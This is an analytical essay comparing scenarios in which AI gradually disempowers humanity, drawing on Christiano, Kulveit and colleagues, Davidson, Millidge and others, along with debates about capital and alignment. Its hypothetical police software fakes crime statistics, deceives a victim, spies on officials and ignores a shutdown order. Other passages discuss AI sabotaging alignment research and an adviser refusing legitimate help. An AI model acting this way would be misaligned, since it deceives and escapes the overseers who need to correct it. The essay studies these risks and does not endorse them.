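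The later accounts leave out the influence-seeking systems, which explained why people could not take control back. Such systems will resist removal, whereas a government can change an incentive by passing a law. Kulveit and colleagues instead explain why people could not take control back mainly by competition, since institutions that hold out against automation lose to those that don't. The loss of control is then permanent only if competitors never agree to stop. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, sees one version of their argument as close to Christiano's "whimper" with somewhat better-aligned AI.

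### One police force, three failures

Suppose a city replaces its patrol officers, dispatchers and detectives with software that directs cameras and drones. Two years later, reported crime has halved and hardly anyone complains. This could be the start of any of the three failures.

**Faked results or ignored orders.** In the version based on *What failure looks like*, developers trained the software to reduce complaints and make residents report feeling safe. There are as many burglaries as before. A woman who reports stolen jewelry gets a friendly call that persuades her she mislaid it, and the software closes the case. The mayor would be appalled if she knew, but she sees the same figures as everyone else.

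The software might also be seeking influence. It does excellent work for years, and the city rewards it with more drones and a larger budget. Then an engineer discovers that it has been spying on council members, and the council votes to shut it down. The mayor orders the drones back to their depots, but they stay in the air, and the emergency system she would use to respond runs on the same software. Christiano sees no sharp distinction between software whose proxy has broken down and software that was never pursuing the proxy, so the city might not know which kind it had bought.

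In the version based on the 2025 paper, the state no longer needs its citizens. Crime really has halved, and the software obeys every lawful order. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government might bring less crime, less petty corruption and better services. But the city now gets most of its revenue from data centers, and it no longer recruits police officers from its neighborhoods.

During a heat wave, the data centers take so much electricity that some districts lose power. Residents plan a march. The software predicts it and closes the streets beforehand, as a traffic-disruption rule requires. The official who wrote the rule had ambulances in mind. The mayor could repeal it, and the software would comply, but her software advisers correctly warn that the data centers may move to a quieter city. Residents can still vote for someone else, but the new mayor will get the same warning.

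**A force that obeys a small elite.** In the version based on the essays, crime has also halved, but the software obeys only the president and a few owners of AI companies. When residents demand that the government reopen their schools, the president orders the arrest of the organizers, and there is no officer who might refuse. Drago and Laine similarly argue that AI armies could act without the cooperation of many people. They are unsure whether this makes coups easier, because a few people could use such an army to seize power, but its software could also strictly limit who may give orders.

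The president might instead choose to keep the schools open and everyone comfortable, as in Laine's best case. The residents would be much better off, but they would have no more say in the decision.

Different changes would help the residents in each version. Software that reported honestly and followed orders would prevent the 2019 failure, but the software in the other two versions already does both. If the city still depended on its residents for taxes and recruits, it would have much more reason to listen to them in the two later versions, but the 2019 software would still fake its figures. A kinder president would help in the third version while in office. In the second, a kinder mayor would still have to worry about losing the data centers.

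The early signs would also differ. In the 2019 version, hospital records of assaults and insurance claims for theft could expose faked figures, unless the software had learned to alter those records too. In the later versions, the same records would confirm that the police were doing a good job. A survey of whether residents felt safe would be useless in the 2019 version, because the developers had trained the software to improve the answers.

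*The Veto Variable* (2026), a theoretical paper about people's power to override AI, treats incentive-driven drift and the behavior of a single AI system as independent routes to the same result, in which people keep formal authority but their decisions have no effect. It identifies Christiano's influence-seeking story as the closest precursor to the single-system route. It also argues that even an AI system with a correct goal of human welfare may lose little by capturing people's power to override it. Because both routes lead to the same end state, the paper concludes that the concern should be that end state rather than any particular route.

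The convergence shows that solving one problem may not be enough, but it doesn't make either route more likely. Anyone trying to prevent the end state also needs to know which route leads to it, since preventing faked figures doesn't help a city that no longer needs its residents. The convergence also doesn't extend to the essays, where the president's orders have plenty of force.

### What Christiano's account already contained

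*What failure looks like* already contains much of the later accounts' description of society, including the competition that punishes states for slowing down. Christiano adds that "appear to be prosperous" is an easily measured goal, so a country's apparent wealth would be poor evidence that things were going well. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect economic growth to hide a loss of human influence. They also cite Christiano for the claim that AI would work too fast and on too large and complex a scale for people to oversee it closely.

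"Gradual Disempowerment" says Christiano argues that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. That fits Part I of his 2019 essay, but the cascade of failures in Part II is sudden. Christiano doubts that a single system would quickly take over.

The investor in Christiano's account has deceptive advisers. In the 2025 paper, an investor's advisers may be honest, but financial markets become too fast and complicated for the investor to make informed decisions. In the essays, obedient AI makes the investor more powerful than ever. Drago and Laine therefore expect the gap between rich and poor to matter more, whereas in Christiano's account even the rich eventually lose control.

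All three accounts expect people to have trouble responding in time, but for different reasons. In Christiano's account, there is no clear moment when people recognize the problem, partly because they could legitimately disagree about whether AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people may not recognize the harm in advance. In the intelligence curse essays, the signs are easier to see, since people lose their jobs and governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies. But by the time most people notice, they may have lost the bargaining power to do anything about it.

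### Premises dropped, kept and added

Both later accounts drop five of the eight premises behind Christiano's: that intent alignment is unsolved, that developers find systems by trial and error without understanding how they reason, that training produces influence-seeking systems, that attempts to suppress such systems fail, and that a shock makes many systems fail at once. Without the second premise, the later accounts could apply just as well if engineers wrote every rule by hand.

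Both successors keep Christiano's premise that companies and governments deploy AI widely. Kulveit and colleagues also keep his idea that people hand over decisions to AI, and they explain the pressure to do so at greater length. Drago and Laine's argument doesn't require people to hand over decisions, because the curse would still apply if executives kept making all the important ones and AI did the work below them.

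The later accounts keep the other two premises but change them. Christiano expects AI to favor goals that are easy to measure, while Kulveit and colleagues expect it to pursue whatever harmful rewards already exist, measurable or not. Christiano also doubts that people can keep repairing their proxies. Kulveit and colleagues agree that checking AI decisions may require more AI, but they add that the institutions people would use to make repairs are themselves becoming less dependent on people. In the essays, people may understand what needs fixing but lack the power to insist on it.

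The most important assumptions that the successors add to the 2019 account are that AI will do nearly all human work better or more cheaply, and that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that losses of human influence spread between the economy, culture and the state. Drago and Laine assume that powerful actors will eventually follow their incentives, even if they care about people.

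The later accounts drop some of Christiano's premises but add others that may also be doubtful, so they are not necessarily more likely to be true. Researchers can study some of Christiano's premises in a laboratory, for example by training AI systems and checking whether any seek influence. The added premises are mainly about economics and politics, and the evidence comes from partial parallels such as slavery, oil states and pensions, none of which involved a whole population whose work nobody needed.

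The later accounts also depend on far more automation. Christiano's police force could start faking its figures while nearly everyone in the city still had a job. Under the later accounts, that city's government would still need its residents' taxes and work, so it would have a strong reason to investigate when they complained about burglaries.

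## Would owning capital keep people influential?

Retired people with large investments do no paid work, but they still have economic influence because companies compete for their money. If people went on owning the world's companies, land and computers after AI had taken over the work, humanity as a whole might lose none of its economic influence.

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could keep their influence by owning capital, even if AI did all the work. Suppose an economy's income is 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. If AI then does all the work and earns no wages, the whole 100 goes to the owners. The owners are people, so people still receive all the income. Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues infer from the loss of wages that human influence will fall without explaining why AI systems would come to own capital.

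Competition alone doesn't explain why people who own capital would lose influence, because an investor can keep up with rivals by letting software make every decision, without oversight, and still keep legal title to the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, Davidson expects them to save very little, because competition among copies of the same program would push their pay down to roughly the cost of the computers they run on. If they earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50 percent and give the money to people.

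A commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, monkeys would have had no need to worry about humans, who would just multiply until they were poor. It would also imply that companies can never grow, since competition should push their revenue down to their costs, yet some companies earn more than they spend and build up a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but he expected them to come close. He also thought the monkeys were a poor comparison, because no part of the human economy serves monkeys, while an economy in which people had all the spending money would serve people.

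Davidson disputes only the claim that all of humanity would lose its economic power. He still expects just a small fraction of people to own capital that earns significant income.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge replies with a historical comparison in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital in Europe and controlled its politics. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investments, which should have favoured people who already had capital, but the landowners became a minor force within 100 to 200 years, even in countries that had no revolution. Millidge expects human owners to lose influence in the same way, even if the change is peaceful.

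Owners of capital can lose influence when a different kind of capital becomes more valuable. A factory could earn far more than a farm and was much easier to expand, so industrialists who started with little overtook families with great estates. Today's houses and company shares may similarly give their owners little claim on the wealth of an AI economy.

An index fund, the obvious way to own a little of everything, would miss most of the growth in a period of upheaval, because it buys shares in a list of established companies and most of the growth comes from new ones. The most successful new companies often need little outside money, because their founders can expand out of profits. Kulveit cited Millidge's essay on this point in his reply to Davidson. Davidson answered that he had in mind AI systems investing on people's behalf, much as venture capitalists do now.

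Another of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But someone else in the discussion noted that the same rules shut out AI systems. So the rules help explain why a few people would pull ahead of everyone else, but not why AI would.

Millidge also argues that owners can never collect all the value their capital produces. A landlord could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. When an industrialist wanted the same field for a factory, only the industrialist knew how much more it was worth, and so kept the extra value. Finally, owners have limited control over what they own. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would also be faster and probably smarter than the owners.

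According to Millidge, even a small leak of value to newcomers would eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing. If they lose 1 percent of their share in every round of growth, they have half of all wealth after 69 rounds and a tenth after 229. If they lose half each time, they have 3 percent after five. But this assumes that no value flows back. If the owners lost 1 percent of their share each round but recovered 1 percent of the newcomers' wealth through taxes or trade, their share would settle at 50 percent. If they recovered 2 percent, it would settle at 67 percent.

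The aristocracy also declined more slowly than the comparison suggests. According to the historian William Rubinstein, landowners still made up more than half of Britain's wealthiest people until about 1880, a century after the first large cotton mills. Cheap American grain then cut farm rents, and the government raised taxes on inherited estates. Some families kept much of their wealth, including the Grosvenors, who own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London and are still among the richest people in Britain. A commenter on Millidge's essay argued that nobles' heirs have generally done very well. Another replied that this counts only the survivors of a class that once made up 5 percent of Hungary's population and 7 or 8 percent of Spain's.

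A more serious problem for Millidge's argument is that industrialists worked for themselves. Another commenter asked readers to imagine landowners who held a share of the capital and also had the same share of industrialists and workers fully devoted to making them richer. Those landowners would have had no reason to fear the new economy. If AI reliably serves its owners, human investors would be in the same position, so Millidge's argument is much stronger for AI that serves them imperfectly.

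### When the shares cross

An example with invented numbers shows how people could get much richer and still lose most of their share. Suppose people direct 95 percent of all wealth and AI systems direct the other 5 percent. Human-directed wealth grows by 15 percent a year and AI-directed wealth by 25 percent. After t years, the ratio of the first to the second is

19 × (1.15 / 1.25)^t = 19 × 0.92^t

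which falls to 1 after about 35 years.

| Year | Human-directed wealth, compared with year 0 | Human-directed share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 95 percent |
| 10 | 4 times | 89 percent |
| 20 | 16 times | 78 percent |
| 35 | 133 times | 51 percent |
| 50 | 1,084 times | 23 percent |
| 70 | 17,736 times | 5 percent |

This is relative disempowerment, and for the first 20 years hardly anyone would have cause to complain.

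If everyone had about equally good AI advisers, as Laine assumes in Astral Codex Ten's summary, the growth rates would be equal and the human share would stay at 95 percent forever. But people could fall behind even if they invested equally well. If both kinds of wealth earned 25 percent a year and people spent 8 percent of theirs each year, human-directed wealth would grow by 15 percent a year (1.25 × 0.92 = 1.15).

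People could also avoid most of the loss by keeping their spending at its first-year level. The human share would then fall only to about 92 percent and stay there. Spending 8 percent would mean spending 133 times as much by year 35 as at the start. Keeping spending level would be easy for people with large fortunes, but not for those with small ones if the price of land and energy were rising.

The result depends on what "AI-directed" means, which the table doesn't define. If it means that software trades on behalf of human owners who can take the money back whenever they like, then people own 100 percent of the wealth in every row, as Davidson says. In that case, the table shows investors who rely on software going from 5 percent of all wealth to half of it at the expense of other people.

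In the same table, humanity loses control of the economy if AI systems own the money themselves. There are also cases in between, where a person owns the money on paper but can't find out how it is being used or change that. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* similarly separates income from control. Citizens who held shares would receive dividends, but they would have some say over companies only if those shares carried votes.

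A 50 percent tax on the gains from AI-directed wealth would also stop the human share from falling, because that wealth would then grow by only 12.5 percent a year. Davidson's critic thought machine income would be about as hard to tax as corporate income, since a machine can blur the line between its own consumption and business investment in many ways.

### Could AI own property, and could people keep theirs?

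AI systems can't currently own anything legally. One of Millidge's readers objected that he seemed to assume AI would have the leverage to change this, and wondered why an AI with that much leverage would keep capitalism at all. The future Millidge describes requires AI systems that are powerful enough to accumulate wealth but still respect everyone else's property.

AI systems might not need a change in the law to own capital, because companies can already own property. If a company had no human managers and its shares belonged to a second company, which it owned in turn, its profits would go to no human. Courts could forbid such arrangements, and Davidson would want every company to be ultimately owned by a human unless there were strong evidence that AI was deeply aligned.

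Others want AI to have property rights. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights for AGI would improve economic outcomes. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the automation company Mechanize, makes a safety argument in an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He thinks AI systems that owned property would come to rely on the legal system that protects it, so they would have a reason not to steal from people or kill them.

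*AI Rights for Human Safety* also favors such rights. A reader asked whether sufficiently capable AI systems would then end up owning everything. Its authors replied that this depends partly on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. This is a much weaker reassurance than Davidson's, because people's position would again depend on their work.

Matthew Barnett, who predicted that wages could fall below subsistence, thinks the law could protect people even if their share of wealth shrank. Commenting on Kulveit and colleagues' paper when it appeared in January 2025, he argued that people could live on income from land, businesses and investments, as retired people do now. He added that the law already protects individuals, although each is weak compared with the rest of humanity combined. He also suggested that a peaceful loss of relative power might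 not be bad, since AI systems may be beings whose interests matter, and compared it to the aristocracy's loss of dominance to everyone else, which few people regret.

Other commenters were unconvinced. One asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Barnett's comparison is also less reassuring because nearly everyone who enforces human law is about as vulnerable as the people it protects, and would be in danger if the law failed. AI systems might have no such reason to preserve protections for humans.

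Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider what would happen if people could not assert ownership over AI. Humans and AI systems would then compete for scarce resources. AI would keep getting better at producing goods and at turning energy and silicon into more AI, while people would need as much food and housing as ever. People would benefit at first, because AI would raise productivity and mostly use resources they don't want. Eventually the competition would make land and energy too expensive for them. The population could shrink without anyone starving, because many people might decide they couldn't afford children.

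But people start out owning the land and could live on it whatever its price. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest forbidding people from transferring some of their resources to AI, which would create "a type of human 'reservation'". Without such a rule, they expect people to sell, because people may be less patient than AI systems, and AI systems that earn higher returns could outbid other people.

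Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people might be able to enforce property rights against more intelligent AI, since the people who determined those rights in the past were not always the most intelligent, and people could threaten to switch off the computers. But if AI gets too far ahead, they write, people would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

The history of actual reservations supports their worry about sales. In 1887, the US Congress began to divide Native American reservations into individual plots, which the owners could eventually sell. By 1934, Native Americans' land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million. The government had sold land it declared surplus, and many owners had sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Settlers' property rights remained secure throughout. This is a problem for Assadi's argument, because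 a group can rely on property law to protect what it owns while using the same law to take other people's land.

Property might also survive because AI companies want it to. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* accepted that nobody would keep anything if AI were misaligned, and that AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute everything. But the commenter saw a strong possibility of something in between, in which AI follows its developer's specification in the spirit the company intended. Such an AI might leave existing property alone.

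### Which people would own the capital?

Even if humanity keeps all the capital, most people may have very little of it. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, examine this case in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument, in a 2013 book, that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, when capital complemented human work and its returns fell as the rich accumulated more of it.

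Capital's share of income in rich countries has usually been between 20 and 40 percent, but Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100 percent under full automation. Their forecast extends Laine's claim in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* to the distribution of income.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income figure to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

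Trammell and Patel expect the real figure to go higher, because rich and poor people own different kinds of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, and a modest house near Kansas City would contribute nothing to an AI economy. The richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares held by American households, while the poorer half own 1 percent. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and ordinary savers mostly can't invest in them. Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or to whichever of their heirs saved the most and invested for the long run.

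The patient savers could also be AI systems. In a 2026 conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel raised the possibility that some people or AI systems might value accumulating wealth for its own sake. If AI systems could own wealth, those that valued accumulating it would gradually overtake human families that spent some of theirs.

A co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", citing Millidge, commented on the essay that AI would probably end up owning capital. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that AI could do everything while property law stayed the same. As long as property law holds, neither criticism undermines the prediction about inequality.

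Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics. They think a democracy would find redistribution easier after full automation, because it would no longer need to let people keep large rewards for hard work. But owners could move their capital abroad more easily, since robot factories don't need skilled workers nearby. Trammell and Patel reject the claim that democracy must fail once people's labor is worthless, arguing that power can also come from the ability to destroy. They think AI may spread that ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build.

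The co-author replied that biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have a reason to want fewer people, or to control them more closely. The reply seems right that the threat would provide much less leverage over such a state. Oman's sultan had to fear the rebels in Dhofar because they could kill soldiers he needed, but a state that depended on almost no human soldiers or officials would have much less to fear from a virus.

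## Would aligned AI prevent disempowerment?

Human owners of capital would have little to fear from an automated economy if AI reliably served them. Some alignment researchers go further and think people could simply ask their AI systems to keep humanity in control once developers have solved alignment. Kulveit and colleagues deny that this would be enough. The two sides disagree partly about how people and institutions would behave, and partly because they mean different things by "aligned".

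### Three meanings of "aligned"

Suppose every fishing captain on a coast buys the same AI system to plan trips. A system aligned with its developer does what the company wants, which might include steering captains to a fuel supplier that pays the company a commission. A system aligned with its user earns each captain as much as possible this season. Every boat then catches more, and after a few years hardly any fish are left, even though every system did what its captain asked. A system aligned with humanity as a whole would leave enough fish to breed, even if its captain wanted a bigger catch.

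Kulveit, replying to Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, described aligned AI as AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts among those wants without egregious mistakes. He thinks such AI could still leave everyone disempowered. He would agree with Davidson if "aligned" meant that AI carried out the "coherent extrapolated volition of humanity", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

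Critics often use "aligned AI" to mean "single-single alignment", in which one AI system serves one person. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues doubted that its scenario was plausible if developers achieved this at little extra cost. But the commenter accepted that aligning AI to a target seriously at odds with humanity, perhaps because of infighting, could cause an existential catastrophe. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom real AI systems will serve.

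Companies and governments build the most capable systems, and Kulveit expects these systems to serve the institutions rather than the people nominally in charge. He thinks prime ministers and chief executives already work largely for their institutions, which reward them with money and status. He also doubted that anyone was seriously trying to align AI with individual people. If a government's AI systems served the state in general, he thinks officials would end up rubber-stamping decisions. If they served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which he expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist.

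Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why AI aligned with a state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. One of Kulveit's co-authors had described a way this could go wrong. A government deploys AI slightly more capable than people. Some officials want its instructions to favor world peace and others want them to favor the national interest, so the instructions mix the two confusingly. Factions keep competing to edit them, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently on the margins. This scenario illustrates power concentration better than the disempowerment of everyone, because the winning faction may still have power.

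### Davidson's objection

Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. He accepts that everyone could lose control even if developers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson's figure is a rough guess he made after a couple of days with the paper. A co-author replied that a danger can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst alternatives, and Davidson qualified his summary in response. By his ratio, someone who put the chance of extreme power concentration at 20 percent would put this outcome at 2 percent, which is still a high probability for a permanent loss of control.

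In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects disempowerment by default even if AI is aligned with its user and developer, because he thinks people will voluntarily give it more and more power. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper put the chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy at about 40 percent, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10 percent. The 40 percent includes rule by a small elite, so it need not conflict with Davidson's guess.

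Davidson finds the paper's mechanisms much more convincing as an account of how most people lose influence while a few keep it. Those few could end up with nearly all the power without staging a coup, by letting competition and cultural change continue.

A small elite could afford to keep everyone else alive. One commenter estimated that feeding all humans would cost only around 1 percent of GDP today. Based on Scott Alexander's figures, a much larger economy might keep them comfortable for a similar share. Everyone else would still depend on the elite's willingness to pay. For them, it may make little practical difference whether a few people have all the power or nobody does, but the difference matters for prevention because limits on who may command AI could prevent rule by a few people but would not help if those people were also losing control.

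### Could AI stay slightly misaligned?

Davidson thinks the paper's scenario is most distinctive if AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He thinks the scenario fails if AI is very well aligned, while badly misaligned AI would raise the older worry about AI takeover.

Davidson doubts that this intermediate state would last. While people were gradually losing influence, millions of superintelligent AI systems could spend years working on alignment, thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans. If they were aligned enough to make some progress, their successors would be better at the work, and progress would compound. If they were too misaligned to make progress, they might be sabotaging the research, which would again be a case of power-seeking AI. Or they might have no motive to help or sabotage it. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this lack of motive and might then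 manage to align AI properly, but he allows that the intermediate state could persist.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Let x measure how misaligned one generation of AI is, and suppose that

x in the next generation = r × x + c

Here r is the fraction of old problems that remains, and c is the number of new problems that more capable systems and harder tasks bring. With no new problems, misalignment x shrinks toward zero if r is below 1 and grows without limit if r is above 1, as in Davidson's two cases. But if r is 0.9 and c is 2, x settles at 20, where new problems arrive as fast as researchers remove old ones.

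Davidson himself considers the possibility that alignment will get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its activities more complex, while society spends a shrinking share of its effort on the problem. Someone explaining Kulveit's view added that AI could seem perfectly aligned and reveal problems only over longer periods. The instability argument is therefore weaker if capabilities keep increasing and people have little incentive to fix defects that don't reduce profits.

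Even moderate misalignment could do more damage once people had lost their economic role. One of Davidson's readers argued that fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while people remained economically indispensable. A co-author of the paper agreed, and noted that even terribly misaligned governments mostly haven't killed a large fraction of their citizens. Alignment and people's economic usefulness could therefore partly substitute for each other, and losing both would be much worse than losing either.

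### Could AI advisers warn people?

Davidson expects leaders with aligned AI to have truthful, superintelligent assistants that can tell them where their decisions are leading. The commenter who defended single-single alignment similarly argued that people would ask AI what would happen under various forms of government and reject any that would lead to total disempowerment.

Kulveit asked who "they" would be, and imagined such a conversation. The adviser confirms that the user is on a path to disempowerment and that escaping it would require massive government reform. It then declines to help, because destabilizing the government is illegal and government-aligned overseers are monitoring the conversation, and offers mental health advice instead. This adviser could be perfectly aligned with its developer and the law.

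An adviser without such restrictions might still not be enough, because leaders often ignore good advice. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which AI that satisfies people's preferences won't create wisdom they lack. Someone may want a good future but also want not to question a cherished belief. AI that respects the second wish is following that person's preferences, even if the person ends up miserable. AI that overrode the wish might do better, but its developers would then be deciding which of the person's preferences count.

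Another commenter replied that people who did listen would keep their influence, so if only 1 percent listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold but would not disappear. Byrnes answered that solving some problems requires nearly everyone to act wisely. For example, if half the relevant leaders let their AI negotiate a treaty to stop companies from cutting back on oversight, but the other half refuse to take part, companies will keep cutting back.

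Good advice also doesn't remove competition. The fishing program might correctly predict that the fish will be gone in six years, and that a captain will be bankrupt in two if she alone reduces her catch. A quota would solve her problem, and AI could help the captains negotiate one. Davidson thinks the leading states and companies could reach similar agreements, because there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly. A defender of the paper was less hopeful and cited the race between AI companies, each of which thinks winning matters more than being careful.

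### How much does staying in control cost?

The same defender proposed a simple model in which two teams, each made up of people and AI, compete for a week and only the more powerful team survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, provided that its human members stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive but its human members would no longer be in power.

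The critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. If developers had solved alignment, B's AI could seek power exactly as A's does and still let B's human members decide how to use what it gains. Keeping humans in charge would then put B at almost no disadvantage.

If developers haven't solved alignment, B has to spend time on it. The critic supposed that B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that a month's extra work has a 50 percent chance of making its AI safe enough. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in a third of cases. Its chance of winning with humans in control is therefore one sixth, compared with a 50 percent chance of winning without the delay. This is a large loss, but B incurs it only once.

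Much depends on whether the loss happens once or every year. A company that gives up a tenth of its market share once keeps 90 percent of it, but one that gives up a tenth of what remains every year has about 12 percent of its original share after 20 years.

The defender expects continuing costs, partly because people would need expensive checks before they could responsibly trust even a perfectly aligned system. An obedient AI might also offer to build its owner a successor that has a 90 percent chance of being aligned and, if it is, will beat the competition. An owner who accepts seven such offers has less than an even chance that every successor is aligned. The owner could therefore lose control even though the original AI did nothing wrong. Davidson would reasonably call this misalignment, but solving alignment once would not have prevented it.

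### Passing the problem to other fields

In the February 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that specialists expect some other field to solve the problem. When warned that people may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When warned that the state may stop needing its citizens, they rely on democratic culture, and when warned that culture may drift too, they turn back to the economy or government. Kulveit compares this to a shell game, in which the pea is always under a different shell. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the same cause would strain all three systems.

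Kulveit writes that alignment researchers often expect future AI to solve gradual disempowerment, and think humanity is doomed if that AI is misaligned. He replies that by the time superintelligent AI exists, weaker AI will already have made people less important within the institutions that build it, and that those institutions will decide whom it serves. He accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control does not come first.

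Kulveit also thinks that researchers at AI companies have professional reasons to avoid the subject. His example is the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes advances in biology in detail but writes little about how an economy without human work should be organized. These reasons may explain why some people ignore the argument, but they aren't evidence that it is right.

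Readers of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* offered simpler explanations. One thought that most people hear a short summary, find it unconvincing and move on. Another wanted detailed examples of how the abstract arguments would work in practice. A commenter on the original paper had similarly asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning votes by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues for AI gods.

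### Davidson's strongest version of the scenario

Davidson tried to construct such a story himself. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI for customers. The United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East each develop their own AI. The AI doesn't seek power, but it is somewhat misaligned, and whoever uses it gains a large advantage.

People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They come to accept AI pursuing its own preferences some of the time, even when it produces nothing they value. They stop caring about what happens in 20 years, or decide that AI should succeed humanity. Companies sell increasingly addictive and flattering products, and invest less in making AI truthful. People who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks.

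Davidson gives several reasons why leaders might not stop this. There are hundreds of them, in companies and governments, and many think their rivals are too evil to make deals with. The leaders themselves wouldn't be killed, so they have little selfish reason to act. Countries can't easily verify one another's promises, because one country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code, and the other country would fear spying. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use AI that gives them a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99 percent of the resources to its own goals.

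Davidson finds the story coherent but thinks cultural change on this scale is unlikely, because culture often changes when older generations die, and in this future they might not. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, and that spending more time with AI could change a culture as mass immigration does. Davidson also expects power to be more concentrated than in his story, which would make it easier for leaders to coordinate.

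He then retold the story assuming alignment was solved. Developers know how to make truthful AI, but they stop selling it because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. To avoid admitting this, they deceive themselves, and eventually even their own employees have no truthful AI. States likewise choose AI that justifies their competitive behavior. The few people who still want the truth own less than 1 percent of wealth, and others dismiss their warnings as attacks.

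Davidson found this more convincing than he expected but still doubted that the danger was large. He argued first that AI has to be truthful whenever people can check its answers, and that this truthfulness might carry over to questions they can't check. Second, employees would want truthful AI for themselves. The second objection seems stronger, because flattery is most rewarded on subjects where nobody can check the answer.

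### A few leaders with obedient AI

If two presidents and three heads of AI companies controlled nearly all the world's AI, and every system did exactly what its owner wanted, everyone else would already have lost their influence. The five could still lose theirs in a few ways.

One leader might defeat the others, which would concentrate power further but leave humans in control. The leaders might also fight a long, destructive contest because they can't agree on how to divide the gains from peace. A co-author of the paper noted that such bargaining has no clearly correct answer. Davidson replies that, at worst, the leaders could wait in a bunker or have their brains scanned while their AI systems compete, and later control whatever those systems have won.

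They might also trade away control of the future. The co-author imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power, after which AI takes full control of the leader's domain. Each such deal pressures rivals to accept one too. But a leader with obedient AI would have no reason to offer it anything. The deal makes sense only if alignment continues to make AI less powerful, so that the leader gains more from AI they can't permanently control. Davidson also expects people with very long lives to become more cautious.

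Finally, even perfectly obedient AI could leave leaders changed for the worse, if they ask for things that ruin them. A commenter on Kulveit's essay imagined a future with about six humans left. Five are permanently intoxicated, and the sixth has become superintelligent through AI assistance but has lost nearly every desire except growth, because competition rewarded the pursuit of growth. Another reader replied that the six would still be in control unless AI had strong legal rights, and would probably live as very rich people do now.

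Davidson seems right that leaders who personally control obedient AI would probably keep their power unless they gave it away or ruined themselves. Kulveit's main reply is that leaders don't control institutions that directly, and probably won't control the institutions' AI either. Neither view is very reassuring for the other eight billion people, because obedient AI would protect them only if it also served them.

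### Is handing over control a loss?

Davidson thinks people should want to hand many decisions to AI if there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned, and that refusing to hand over control to such AI could be a grave mistake. He thinks humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better in all these respects. A person whose adviser understands a complicated tax law may have more control over the outcome than a person who insists on reading the law alone.

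His condition is demanding, and in the comments he suggested that it should be stricter than AI never seeking power. Byrnes pointed out that AI that makes unwise people wiser has to change what they want, so people are no longer fully in control of the process and developers may have to get it right the first time. Kulveit worries that people's values contradict one another, and that AI could extrapolate them to almost any conclusion, including terrible ones. He acknowledges that existing AI systems sometimes extrapolate values surprisingly sensibly.

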